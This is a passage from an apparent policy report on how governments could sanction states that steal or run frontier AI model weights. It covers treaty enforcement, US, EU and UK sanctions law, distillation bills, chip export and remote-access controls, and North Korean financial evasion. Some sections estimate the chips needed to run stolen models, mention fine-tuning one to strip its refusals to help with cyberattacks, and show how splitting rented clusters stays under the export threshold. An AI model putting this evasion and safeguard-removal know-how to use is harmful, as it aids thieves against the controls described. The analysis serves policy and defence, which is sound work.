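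Under Article XI of the draft, if a member breaks the agreement, an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China can call for sanctions. It decides by consensus, so either country could block the call. Article XII also covers states that have not joined, and permits "Protective Actions", which include sabotage through computer networks, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, members should first try measures such as trade and asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.

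Article XII applies when a state is working towards artificial superintelligence, or is about to, in violation of the draft's limits. The article does not list stealing or running a model as a violation, but training a stolen model further can exceed a limit. The draft bans additional training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the ceiling for new models, and treats unauthorised training beyond the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A state that never joined can still object that it cannot violate limits it never accepted. An explicit clause on acquiring or running stolen frontier weights would at least make clear what the members intended to sanction.

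Scher and colleagues base Protective Actions on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, and argue that the speed of the threat may justify acting first. But Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and copying a file is not one. Refusing to sell chips needs no such justification, so members could make their sanctions easier to defend legally by basing them on separate provisions. Members would promise not to retaliate against one another for Protective Actions that meet the draft's conditions, but a target that never joined would not have made that promise.

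A state that withdraws would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters before leaving. Article XII would continue to apply to it. Because a former member agreed to those terms when it joined, the other members have a stronger claim against it than against a state that never joined. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the NPT.

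An outsider's progress could also give members a reason to leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that China and the NATO countries sign while some states with modest AI capability do not. He suggests that members could treat a realistic chance of an outsider overtaking them as a fundamental change of circumstances, which can justify withdrawal under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. He recommends four months' notice because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. An outsider that stole the weights and already had enough chips would need less time. Under Finke's rule, members might have only a few months to contain that state before others began to leave.

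### American laws already in force

Before using IEEPA, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or in substantial part from abroad. The president may then forbid Americans to deal with the target and freeze any of its property under U.S. jurisdiction. No court has to approve the order in advance. Presidents have used the act against governments, including North Korea's, and against companies and individuals.

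In April 2015, President Obama used IEEPA to issue Executive Order 13694 on malicious cyber activity. It allows the government to freeze the property of those who steal trade secrets by computer for commercial advantage or private gain, if the theft threatens US security or the US economy. It also covers those who knowingly receive or use the stolen secrets, if they do so for the same purposes or are commercial entities. A foreign AI company that ran stolen weights would fit this description well, but an army unit using them to plan operations would not.

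In January 2025 President Biden amended the order to add, among other things, a ground for sanctioning people who break into American or allied computers. This ground reduces the need to prove that the hacker had a commercial motive, but it does not help much against a government that later acquires the file from someone else. In June 2025 President Trump limited the order to foreign persons.

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act would cover insiders as well as hackers, because it does not require that the theft happen by computer. It would also cover anyone who knowingly benefited. If a company meets the act's test, the president must impose at least five of twelve listed penalties, which include blocking sanctions, export restrictions and a ban on large loans from American banks. Individuals face frozen assets and a visa ban. The president can waive the penalties in the national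 interest.

In February 2026, three years after the act became law, the State Department reportedly used it for the first time, against Operation Zero, a Russian broker that buys and sells exploits, which are tools for breaking into phones and computers. Peter Williams, a former manager at the American defence contractor L3Harris, had pleaded guilty in October 2025 to stealing eight of his employer's cyber tools and selling them to a Russian broker. An insider could likewise steal model weights and supply them to a broker, who would look for customers. The government had an unusually strong case against Operation Zero, however, because Williams had confessed.

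### European and British cyber sanctions

The European Union created its cyber sanctions regime in May 2019. If all 27 member governments agree, they can freeze the assets of people and organisations behind serious cyberattacks and ban individuals from travelling to the Union. The regime mainly covers attacks on the Union and its members, but the governments can extend it to attacks on other countries for foreign-policy reasons. In judging how serious an attack was, they can consider the data stolen and the economic benefit to the attacker.

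The EU's first listings, in July 2020, included Huaying Haitai, a Chinese company accused of supporting Operation Cloud Hopper, a campaign in which hackers broke into multinational companies' systems and took commercially sensitive data. Under the EU rules, listing someone does not amount to holding a foreign state responsible. European governments could therefore sanction the hackers behind a theft of model weights without proving that a foreign state had directed them.

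Britain's 2020 regulations allow a minister to impose sanctions alone, on reasonable grounds to suspect involvement in the cyber activity they cover. That includes activity that causes economic loss or harms commercial interests, in Britain or elsewhere, so the regulations would fit a theft from an American AI company more easily than the EU's rules would. Neither regime clearly covers a state that buys a stolen model after the intrusion and only runs it.

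The rules of evidence also differ. In the United States, the government can defend a sanctions listing by showing classified material to the judge in private. In the 2013 *Kadi* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice required a sufficiently solid factual basis for at least one of the stated reasons for a listing. If the authorities withhold material from the court, the judges decide without it. A US court could therefore uphold a listing that relied on a secret source inside a foreign military, while the EU court could annul the same listing. European governments might hesitate to join such a listing even if they believed the accusation.

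### The House and Senate bills

In 2026, the U.S. Congress considered two bills on distillation that share much of their text. Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, both Republicans, introduced the House bill, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, in April. Two Republicans and two Democrats sponsor the Senate bill, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), known as the BLADE Act.

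| Provision | U.S. House of Representatives bill (H.R. 8283) | U.S. Senate bill (BLADE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Foreign attackers of any nationality, and foreign sellers of fraudulent accounts | The same |
| Countries singled out | China, Russia, and other countries under a US arms embargo if the State Department designates them | The same, but Commerce designates |
| Act that triggers listing | Unauthorised "querying" of a closed American model to replicate, train or improve another model | Unauthorised "extraction" for the same purposes |
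| Who identifies attackers | State Department, with other agencies | Commerce Department, with other agencies |
| Entity List | A committee of agencies votes on whether to add attackers | Commerce must add attackers |
| Blocking sanctions | The president may impose them | The president must impose them |
| Waiver | None | Allowed if the president certifies a national interest to Congress |

The opening statements of both bills list model weights among the things that attackers obtain. But the operative definition in the House bill depends on querying a model, which means sending it requests. A hacker who copies the weights file sends no requests, so the act probably would not cover theft of the model itself, despite its title.

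The BLADE Act's broader word, "extraction", could cover a hacker who gets past access controls and takes the file. But the Act applies only if the hacker intends to replicate, develop, train or improve "another" model, and a state that ran the stolen file unchanged could argue there was no other model. Neither bill covers a buyer that took no part in the extraction. The existing trade-secrets act therefore fits stolen weights better than either bill.

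Both bills let officials infer an attacker's purpose from circumstances such as the volume of requests, coordinated use of several accounts, or timing that matches another model's development. This evidence could support a listing over distillation even if nobody outside the company saw its training data. It would be much less useful for weight theft, since an intruder may need only one account and one download.

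The House bill's Entity List vote covers only attacks after the government finishes its first assessment, which is due 180 days after the bill becomes law. Moonshot's alleged 2026 campaigns would not qualify, but the president could still freeze its assets over them, and Commerce could add it to the list under existing powers. The BLADE Act has no such cut-off. Both bills exempt food, medicine and humanitarian aid.

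A law that requires sanctions differs less than it seems to from one that permits them, because it can still let the administration avoid imposing them. In September 2026 President Trump signed a Russia sanctions law with mandatory penalties and a waiver. He waived its new sanctions and tariffs 28 days later, on October 16, according to Legal 500's *Graham Act Codifies Russia Sanctions, But Presidential Waiver Defers Most Risk* (2026). The BLADE Act has a similar provision, but a reluctant administration might not need it, because the penalties apply only to attackers whom the Commerce Department has identified. The department could prevent the penalties by identifying nobody.

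A more basic objection concerns companies' terms of service. Under both bills, extraction counts as an attack if it breaks a term that forbids training on a model's outputs, even if the customer used its real name and evaded no technical barrier. An American company could then widen the grounds for federal sanctions by rewriting its own terms. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the main federal computer-crime law narrowly, partly because a broader reading could have made it a crime to break a website's terms. Congress may impose sanctions for conduct that is not a crime, but other governments are unlikely to regard a breach of contract as a threat to their security.

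The bills' supporters can answer that breaking the terms is not enough, because the customer must also be using the outputs to build or improve another model. This narrows the problem, but private companies still decide which customers may use outputs this way. The objection barely applies to sanctions for stolen weights, because breaking into a company's servers is illegal regardless of its contracts. A law against weight theft could define the offence as copying the weights without permission, or knowingly receiving or running the copy.

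Neither bill had become law by the start of December 2026. In June, Huizenga proposed adding his text to a larger bill, apparently the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) put the Commerce Department in charge of the assessment instead of the State Department, but kept the sanctions optional. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own defence bill that month by 18 votes to 9. In July, an attempt to bring that bill to the floor failed by 50 votes to 46, according to Mondaq's *Senate NDAA Provision Seeks To Restrict Defense Industry Stock Buybacks, Shareholder Dividends*. The full House had passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

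The BLADE Act's best chance of becoming law in late 2026 was through the final defence bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that lawmakers were circulating possible language for that bill that included some of the Act's provisions, alongside several bills on chip exports. The Republican speaker and the Democratic leader in the House both supported adding chip restrictions, but that does not mean they supported sanctions for distillation. Any bill still pending when the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027 lapses, and its sponsors would have to start again. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) notes that Democrats will then control the committees in both chambers.

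### Informational materials and tariffs

IEEPA does not let the president regulate the import or export of "information or informational materials", whatever their format. Congress added this exemption in 1988 to protect books, films and similar works, and widened it in 1994. A weights file is a long list of numbers that anyone can send over the internet, so a company could argue that it qualifies as information. In 2020 two federal judges accepted a similar argument about TikTok videos when they blocked the Trump administration's restrictions on the app.

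The argument would matter most if a state stole a model and then published the weights. An American who downloaded the file could claim that IEEPA gave the president no power to forbid it. The government could reply that weights work more like software than like a book. It could also cite Treasury rules in some sanctions programmes that deny the exemption to works that do not yet exist at the time of the transaction. Under those rules, a finished weights file might qualify, but a paid service that generates new answers on request might not. The BLADE Act's blocking sanctions rely on IEEPA but do not mention the exemption, so the Act leaves the question open.

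The exemption is only a minor obstacle to most of the sanctions considered here. Freezing a company's bank account or refusing to sell it chips does not regulate the movement of information. The Entity List rests on a separate statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An American developer could also sue someone who used its stolen weights, regardless of what IEEPA allowed the president to do.

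In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided in February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The president can still use the act to ban a country's goods altogether, but a tariff over a stolen model would need another legal basis. Congress can provide one, as it did in the September law on Russia. Mondaq's *Newly Enacted Law Targeting Russia Creates Novel Tariff Authority Over Third-Country Imports* explains that the law authorises tariffs of up to 100 percent on all goods from certain countries that buy Russian oil or gas or help Russia evade sanctions. Congress could write a similar provision for countries that harbour stolen models.

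The closest precedent in existing law is section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs in response to unreasonable foreign practices that burden American commerce. The first Trump administration used it against China in 2018, partly over the theft of trade secrets through computer networks. The government must investigate first, which can take a year. A blocking order under IEEPA can take effect on the day the president signs it.

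## Technology sanctions and the computing power a stolen model needs

Large models run on AI chips, processors that carry out many simple calculations at once. The American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. If the governments that control this supply cut it off, a stolen weights file is much less useful to the thief.

The thief also has to pay for machines and electricity for as long as it uses the model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that stealing weights saves only the cost of training. A thief who used a model as heavily as customers use today's leading ones would spend far more on running it than the theft saved. This is a good argument about a company that wants millions of customers, but an intelligence service might need only a few dozen copies to search foreign computer systems for weaknesses. The value of withholding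 chips therefore depends on what the thief wants the model for.

### The chips needed for each use

The usual unit of computing power is Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 with 80 gigabytes of memory. Suppose the stolen model has one trillion weights and stores each in 8 bits, or one byte. The file takes up 1,000 gigabytes, which thirteen chips can hold. The model also needs memory for the text it is working on, and manufacturers usually sell these chips in servers of eight, so a practical minimum is two servers, with sixteen chips and 1,280 gigabytes.

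The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require members to declare any cluster larger than sixteen H100s for monitoring. They put the price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. They set the limit with training in mind. Sixteen H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where the draft's monitoring of training begins, and two years to reach the 10^24 FLOP ceiling. But stolen weights need no further training, so a thief's agents could run the model on sixteen H100s inside a member state without declaring them.

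The minimum number of chips depends on the model's size and how its weights are stored. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the file, so a trillion-weight model fits on a single eight-chip server, though this usually lowers the model's quality somewhat. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would need 1,400 gigabytes even at 4 bits, more than sixteen H100s can hold. The leading American developers do not publish the sizes of their models.

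Two servers can run many copies of a model at once, each handling one conversation or software agent, because the copies share one set of weights. If each copy needs 5 gigabytes of its own, the 280 gigabytes of memory left after loading the weights can hold 56 copies, or about 50 with a margin. Running 5,000 copies then takes 100 pairs of servers, or 1,600 chips, which cost about $50 million. A skilled operator could use several times fewer chips by having larger groups of them share the weights. But the best models often work through a hard problem at length before they answer, and a thief short of chips would have to wait longer for each result.

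Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, for example to remove its refusals to help with cyberattacks. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text. Fine-tuning a model with a trillion weights on a billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 × 10^9 = 6 × 10^21 FLOP, which sixteen H100s can do in less than five days. Memory is the tighter limit. Adjusting every weight takes about 16 bytes per weight, because the software also stores the pending changes and a record of earlier ones. A trillion weights would need 16 terabytes, or 200 chips. Another method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, which requires little more than the sixteen chips.

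Training a successor to a stolen model takes far more computing power than running the stolen model. A training run of 10^27 FLOP, about twice what Epoch AI estimated for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, would need about 117,000 H100 chips to finish in 100 days. This estimate is based on the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, at which one H100 performs about 8.55 × 10^21 FLOP in that time. The chips would cost about $3.7 billion at the 2025 price, excluding buildings and power.

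| Use of a stolen trillion-weight model | H100 chips | Cost of chips | Chance of finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running about 50 copies | 16 | $0.5 million | Poor |
| Fine-tuning every weight | 200 | $6 million | Poor to uncertain |
| Running 5,000 copies | 1,600 | $50 million | Uncertain |
| Training a successor in 100 days | 117,000 | $3.7 billion | Good |

The last column follows rough estimates by Scher and colleagues. They think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with around 10,000 H100s, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect it to be hard to find one with fewer than 100. A search inside a hostile state would be harder because local authorities would not help.

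Denying chips to a state that has stolen a model can prevent or seriously delay its training of a successor, at least if the state cannot make its own chips. It can also limit how many copies of the model the state can run, if it keeps the state to a few hundred chips. It is unlikely to stop the state from running fifty copies or removing the model's safeguards. Fifty copies could search for flaws in foreign software day and night, though they would not transform an economy.

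The protection against a successor also weakens over time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that trend continued, a successor that took 117,000 chips to train would take about 13,000 two years later.

### Export licences and the Entity List

Export controls put the duty to comply on the seller. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. A company that wants to ship AI servers abroad has to check what it is selling, where the goods are going, who will receive them and how the recipient will use them.

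BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), roughly its speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its rating is 989 × 16 = 15,824. A data-centre chip rated 4,800 or more generally falls into the main controlled category. Before November 2026, the seller needed a licence to send such chips to about 40 countries, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains. The seller also needed a licence to supply a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the chips were going to its office in Germany.

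The seller also checks the customer's name against the Entity List. For most listed parties, the seller needs a licence to send anything that BIS regulates, including ordinary goods such as office computers that it could otherwise ship without one. A listing does not freeze the party's assets or stop Americans from buying its products. A listed party can also easily evade the restrictions by setting up a company under a new name. On September 30, 2025, BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), but it later suspended the change until November 9, 2026.

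In July 2026 BIS confirmed that it was investigating whether Moonshot and other Chinese companies had access to advanced American chips. An administration official told The Information that discussions about adding Moonshot to the list were preliminary. The trade truce with Beijing made Washington reluctant to add Chinese companies. A listing would have had little effect on Moonshot's supply of AI chips, since sellers already needed a licence to provide them. It would have even less effect on a North Korean ministry. The list is more useful against intermediaries, such as a trading company in a country that can otherwise buy freely.

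TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan, so controls that covered only exports from the United States would miss them. Under the foreign direct product rule, US controls also apply to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology or equipment. A Taiwanese factory may therefore need US permission to ship an advanced chip to Iran, even if the chip never enters the United States. Squire Patton Boggs, a law firm, notes that BIS added two more such rules in December 2024, along with controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip. The stated aims were to delay China's development of advanced AI and to impair its chip industry.

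The US government can approve exports that require a licence, and it has approved sales to China, its main rival. In January 2026, BIS set conditions for licensing some advanced chips to China. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment (Federal Register, 2026). Applicants must also list remote users in China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and several other places. If American customers bought a million units of an approved chip, up to half a million could go to China, far more than a state needs to run a stolen model.

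The United States also planned to control exports of weights themselves. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a licensing category for them, but BIS never enforced the rule and removed the category in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A thief would not have applied for a licence, but prosecutors might have used the category to bring an extra charge against a broker who passed American weights on from a third country.

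### Rented computing and the November 2026 rule

A state that cannot buy chips may still be able to rent them in a data centre abroad, without importing any hardware. BIS used to advise that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider shipped nothing to the user (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

That changed on November 19, 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Each H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the threshold is about 758 H100s. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing*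 (2026) counts 22 countries whose companies the rule restricts, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a supplier must obtain information about how a data centre checks its customers, and that if the data centre refuses, BIS will presume the supplier knew of the forbidden use. The controls still apply after delivery, so the owner of a data centre in Europe needs a licence if the centre later takes on a large Chinese customer. Restricted companies should not be able to avoid the rule by using a foreign intermediary, because it also covers customers that train or provide models for them, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

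The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Qualifying American companies are exempt. BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and a lower status in the export control system. The rule therefore puts some of the pressure on governments that have not stolen a model but whose data centres a thief might use.

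The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed Congress to give it the power to regulate remote access. A foreign data-centre company could argue that BIS has now claimed that power without Congress granting it.

The threshold is too high to stop ordinary use of a stolen model. By the estimate above, 758 H100s could run more than 2,000 copies. The rule adds together the capacity of linked data centres that work as a single pool, which makes sense for training, where thousands of chips constantly exchange data. Separate copies of a finished model do not need to communicate, so a state could rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected data centres and stay under the limit in all of them. A much lower threshold would close that gap, but data centres would then have to investigate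 many more small customers.

### Delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

A week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported delays at two Chinese developers. The report, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, relies on unnamed people familiar with the companies, and neither company had commented. Anthropic has accused both companies of distillation, not of stealing weights, so the case is only an analogy for weight theft.

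Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion weights, in November, but the release was delayed. One source attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective defences against distillation, which OpenAI and Anthropic had built themselves and which did not depend on any government rule. Z.ai still hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the source thought the new restrictions could delay the release further, to early 2027 or later.

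Moonshot is more exposed to the rule because it rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A source expected K4 around the middle of 2027, about six months later than that pace would suggest. The company expects a gap of 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, which is the worst case. According to VOA, some existing providers have until February 17, 2027 to obtain permission, and BIS will decide case by case. But the rule may have had an effect earlier, as The Information reported in November that Moonshot had dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data centre.

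Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that defences against distillation slow the refinement of existing models in the near term, while limits on rented computing matter more for the large training runs behind new flagship models. This fits what the sources said, though they may have had their own motives. A company that has missed a deadline may prefer to blame Washington, and one that wants a licence has a reason to exaggerate the harm.

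Both companies were already adapting. Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta, was looking for computing power in Europe and planned to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion weights, which the company says performs like models about three or four times that size.

Only the evidence about computing applies to weight theft, because defences against distillation cannot slow a thief that already has the weights. That evidence is also limited, because Moonshot's difficulty is with training new models, which requires far more chips than running a stolen one.

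### Smuggled chips

Nobody knows how many AI chips smugglers have taken into China. A widely cited 2025 estimate by CNAS put the number for 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because CNAS had to extrapolate from press reports of individual deals and other incomplete evidence. Investigations of particular sales give firmer figures, but only as minimums. The Financial Times examined sales contracts and company filings in 2025 and found that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in three months. In December 2025, American prosecutors described one network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips.

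The uncertainty in the CNAS estimate hardly matters for running a stolen model, because even 10,000 H100s, the low end of the range, could run about 31,000 copies. It matters a great deal for training a successor, which would take more than four-fifths of the chips in the median estimate. Those chips would all have to be connected by fast links, but smugglers sell to many separate buyers.

Russia's imports since 2022 show how well a large economy can obtain restricted components when many governments try to stop it. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States and its allies banned exports to Russia of chips and other goods that it uses in weapons. The KSE Institute, a research centre in Kyiv, calculated from trade data that Russia still imported $8.77 billion of these "battlefield goods" in the first ten months of 2023, only 10 percent less than before the sanctions. Bloomberg reported,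 from Russian customs data, that Russia imported $1.7 billion of chips alone in the first nine months of that year. American and European companies had made most of those chips, which generally reached Russia through other countries.

The controls did raise prices. Researchers at the Bank of Finland found that the prices of restricted goods from China rose by 87 percent for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 percent for buyers elsewhere. Trade values therefore overstate the quantity of goods Russia received, because they include the mark-up. An 87 percent mark-up would raise the cost of sixteen H100s from $500,000 to $935,000, which almost any government could afford, and the cost of the chips for a successor model from $3.7 billion to about $6.8 billion.

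Most of Russia's imports were ordinary components for missiles, drones and vehicles, which are cheaper and easier to hide than AI servers. But AI servers have reached Russia too. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 high-end Dell servers there between April and August, for about $300 million. Each server can hold eight AI chips. If all were full, the shipments contained 8,888 chips, enough for more than 27,000 copies of the model in the example.

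Much less is known about North Korea and Iran. North Korean scientists have published research on machine learning, but no public evidence shows a large cluster of data-centre AI chips in the country. Iran's best-known public supercomputer, Simorgh, ran at 0.56 petaflops when the government unveiled it in 2021. One modern server with eight H100s has about the same peak speed on the high-precision arithmetic that scientists use. Neither country is likely to be able to train a frontier model soon. It is hard to tell from public information whether either could run a stolen one, because sixteen chips fit in a single room and a small smuggling operation could supply them.

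### Huawei and the growth of Chinese chips

Critics of export controls, including Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, argue that the controls push China to build a chip industry that will make them useless. China was already trying to replace foreign chips before the controls began, and set up a national fund to do so in 2014. Still, the controls gave Chinese AI companies a strong reason to buy slower domestic chips and to help improve them. Z.ai and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei to build systems on its Ascend processors, as Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA.

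Huawei does not publish its output, so the available figures are estimates and plans. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. A 910C is about four-fifths as fast as an H100, so the 2026 plan would provide about as much computing power as 480,000 H100s.

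Part of this supply was made abroad. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that Huawei had obtained more than two million Ascend processor dies from TSMC through intermediaries, and each 910C uses two. As that stock runs down, Huawei depends more on scarce high-bandwidth memory and on Chinese factories, which cannot buy the most advanced foreign chipmaking machines.

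Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's chip output would provide about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. So the controls may preserve or even widen the American lead while China's own supply grows. Chan expects the gap in model performance to widen in the near term and the Chinese industry to become less vulnerable over time.

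For a stolen model, however, the absolute number of chips matters more than the share. Huawei's planned output for 2026 would be about four times what the successor in the example requires, if Chinese companies could make the chips work together reliably. Triolo doubts that they can yet, and calls 2027 a critical year for showing whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs. Running a finished model is much easier, and China could run a stolen American one without Nvidia chips. Huawei's 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, so eight can barely hold a trillion weights at 8 bits each, and sixteen leave ample room for working memory.

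Iran and North Korea cannot make comparable chips, but they could try to buy them from China. If China joined the AI agreement, the draft's restrictions on chip sales to outsiders would cover Huawei as well as Nvidia, and the members would control nearly all the world's supply. If China stayed outside, every improvement in Huawei's chips would make it harder for the members to deny computing power to anyone else.

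## Financial sanctions and North Korea's cyber theft

Iran and North Korea would have to buy the chips to run a stolen model, and financial sanctions restrict their access to money and to ways of paying. North Korea is the most useful test case because it has stolen billions of dollars in cryptocurrency despite years of severe financial sanctions. Cryptocurrency, like a weights file, is data that a thief can move across borders in seconds, but unlike the weights, it is of little use until someone else accepts it.

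### How financial sanctions stop a payment

Suppose a company in Macau owes a supplier in Singapore $1 million. The company's bank keeps dollars at a New York bank in what is called a correspondent account. The New York bank deducts the $1 million from that account and passes it to the American bank that holds dollars for the supplier's bank. This is called dollar clearing. The money may be in New York for only seconds, but American law applies while it is there, and American banks check the parties' names against the Treasury's sanctions list.

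If a party is under blocking sanctions, the American bank must freeze the money and may not send it back. The sanctioned party still owns the money but cannot use it without a Treasury licence. A freeze covers only assets under the jurisdiction of the United States or another government that imposes the same sanctions.

Banks extend the effect of sanctions by dropping customers who might expose them to penalties, a practice called de-risking. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion, mainly over dollar payments for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. If a customer brings in $50,000 a year in fees, even a tiny risk of such a penalty makes the account not worth keeping, and closing it is cheaper than investigating it. Honest traders and aid agencies also lose accounts this way.

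Secondary sanctions can reach payments that never pass through the United States. In September 2017 President Trump authorised the Treasury to cut off from the US financial system any foreign bank that knowingly handled significant transactions connected with trade with North Korea, in whatever currency. Most international banks would lose far more from being cut off than they could earn from North Korean customers. The threat is weaker against a small bank that does no dollar business. It is also less credible against a very large one, because cutting off a major Chinese bank would hurt American companies as well.

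### Banco Delta Asia

In September 2005 the US Treasury declared Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, a "primary money laundering concern". It accused the bank of helping North Korean companies launder money from counterfeiting and drug smuggling. The Treasury acted under Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which lets it make such a finding on reasonable grounds and then require American banks to take special measures. It proposed barring them from holding correspondent accounts for the bank.

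Depositors rushed to withdraw their money from Banco Delta Asia after the US Treasury acted against the bank, according to NCNK's *BDA Overview*. Macau's banking authorities, not the Treasury, then froze 50 North Korean accounts worth $24 million (Heritage Foundation, *Banco Delta Asia Ruling Complicates North Korean Nuclear Deal*). In March 2006, American officials told a North Korean delegation that the US action was a regulation to protect the US financial system, not a sanction on North Korea (*Treasury Briefs North Korea on U.S. Financial System Protections*, 2006), though the distinction made little practical difference to North Korea.

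The bank had been worth much more to North Korea than the frozen balance. *Banco Delta Asia comes clean over purchase of gold from North Korea* reports that the bank admitted buying 9.2 tonnes of North Korean gold in three years, which raised about $120 million. North Korea also had trouble replacing the bank. In December 2005 FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau, warned American banks that North Korea might be seeking accounts elsewhere (*Guidance to Financial Institutions on the Provision of Banking Services*, 2005), and banks in several countries closed North Korean accounts. The warning and the closures came before the ban on correspondent accounts had legal force, since the Treasury did not make it final until March 2007.

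North Korea was so angry about the freeze that it boycotted nuclear talks for more than a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. backs release of N. Korea funds*. In October 2006 it tested its first nuclear device. On February 13, 2007, it agreed to shut down its Yongbyon reactor, and the United States agreed to resolve the dispute over the accounts within about a month, The Washington Times (2007) reported. The two governments then agreed that the full sum, about $25 million, would be returned, and North Korea pledged to spend it on humanitarian and educational purposes. The US Treasury Department left the release to Macau's authorities and kept its ban on the bank.

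Commercial banks did not want to handle the money, even with American consent. It moved in June 2007 through the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and Russia's central bank to a North Korean account at a Russian bank. North Korea shut the reactor the following month. The Treasury did not withdraw its ban on Banco Delta Asia until August 2020, after a decade of appeals and the settlement of a lawsuit, according to NK News' *US lifts sanctions against Macao bank accused of North Korea money laundering*.

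The case is modest evidence that financial pressure can compel a state to act. North Korea wanted the frozen money back, and it took a step that inspectors could verify in exchange for Washington's help in returning it. But North Korea had tested a nuclear device while the money was frozen, and it tested another in 2009. The trouble over the transfer also shows that a government cannot easily reverse de-risking, because private banks decide for themselves whom to serve. A state that had stolen a model might reasonably doubt that banks would do business with it again even if it complied.

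### UN resolutions, American listings and the monitors

The UN Security Council tightened its financial sanctions on North Korea in 2016 and 2017. Resolution 2270 of March 2016 ordered states to close North Korean banks' branches and correspondent accounts in their countries. Resolution 2321, that November, ordered them to close their own banks' offices in North Korea. Resolutions in 2017 banned most of the country's main exports, and the last of them required states to send North Korean workers home by December 2019. By then North Korea had few legal ways left to earn or move foreign currency.

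American sanctions increasingly targeted the hackers and the people who handled the stolen money. In September 2019 the Treasury sanctioned three North Korean hacking groups, including Lazarus, which the United States blames for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. In March 2020 it sanctioned two Chinese traders whom it accused of laundering about $100 million in stolen cryptocurrency. In May 2023 it sanctioned one person and four organisations, and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance helped the authorities seize $4.4 million linked to North Korea (KBS World's *Binance*).

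The Treasury also sanctioned mixers, services that pool many users' coins and pay them out to new addresses so that outsiders cannot easily trace them. It listed Blender in May 2022, Tornado Cash in August 2022 and Sinbad in November 2023. Blender and Sinbad had operators who held customers' coins. Tornado Cash is a set of unalterable programs on the Ethereum blockchain. A user deposits coins in a common pool, receives a secret code, and later uses the code to withdraw the same amount to an unconnected address. The Treasury said that Lazarus had used Tornado Cash to launder more than $455 million.

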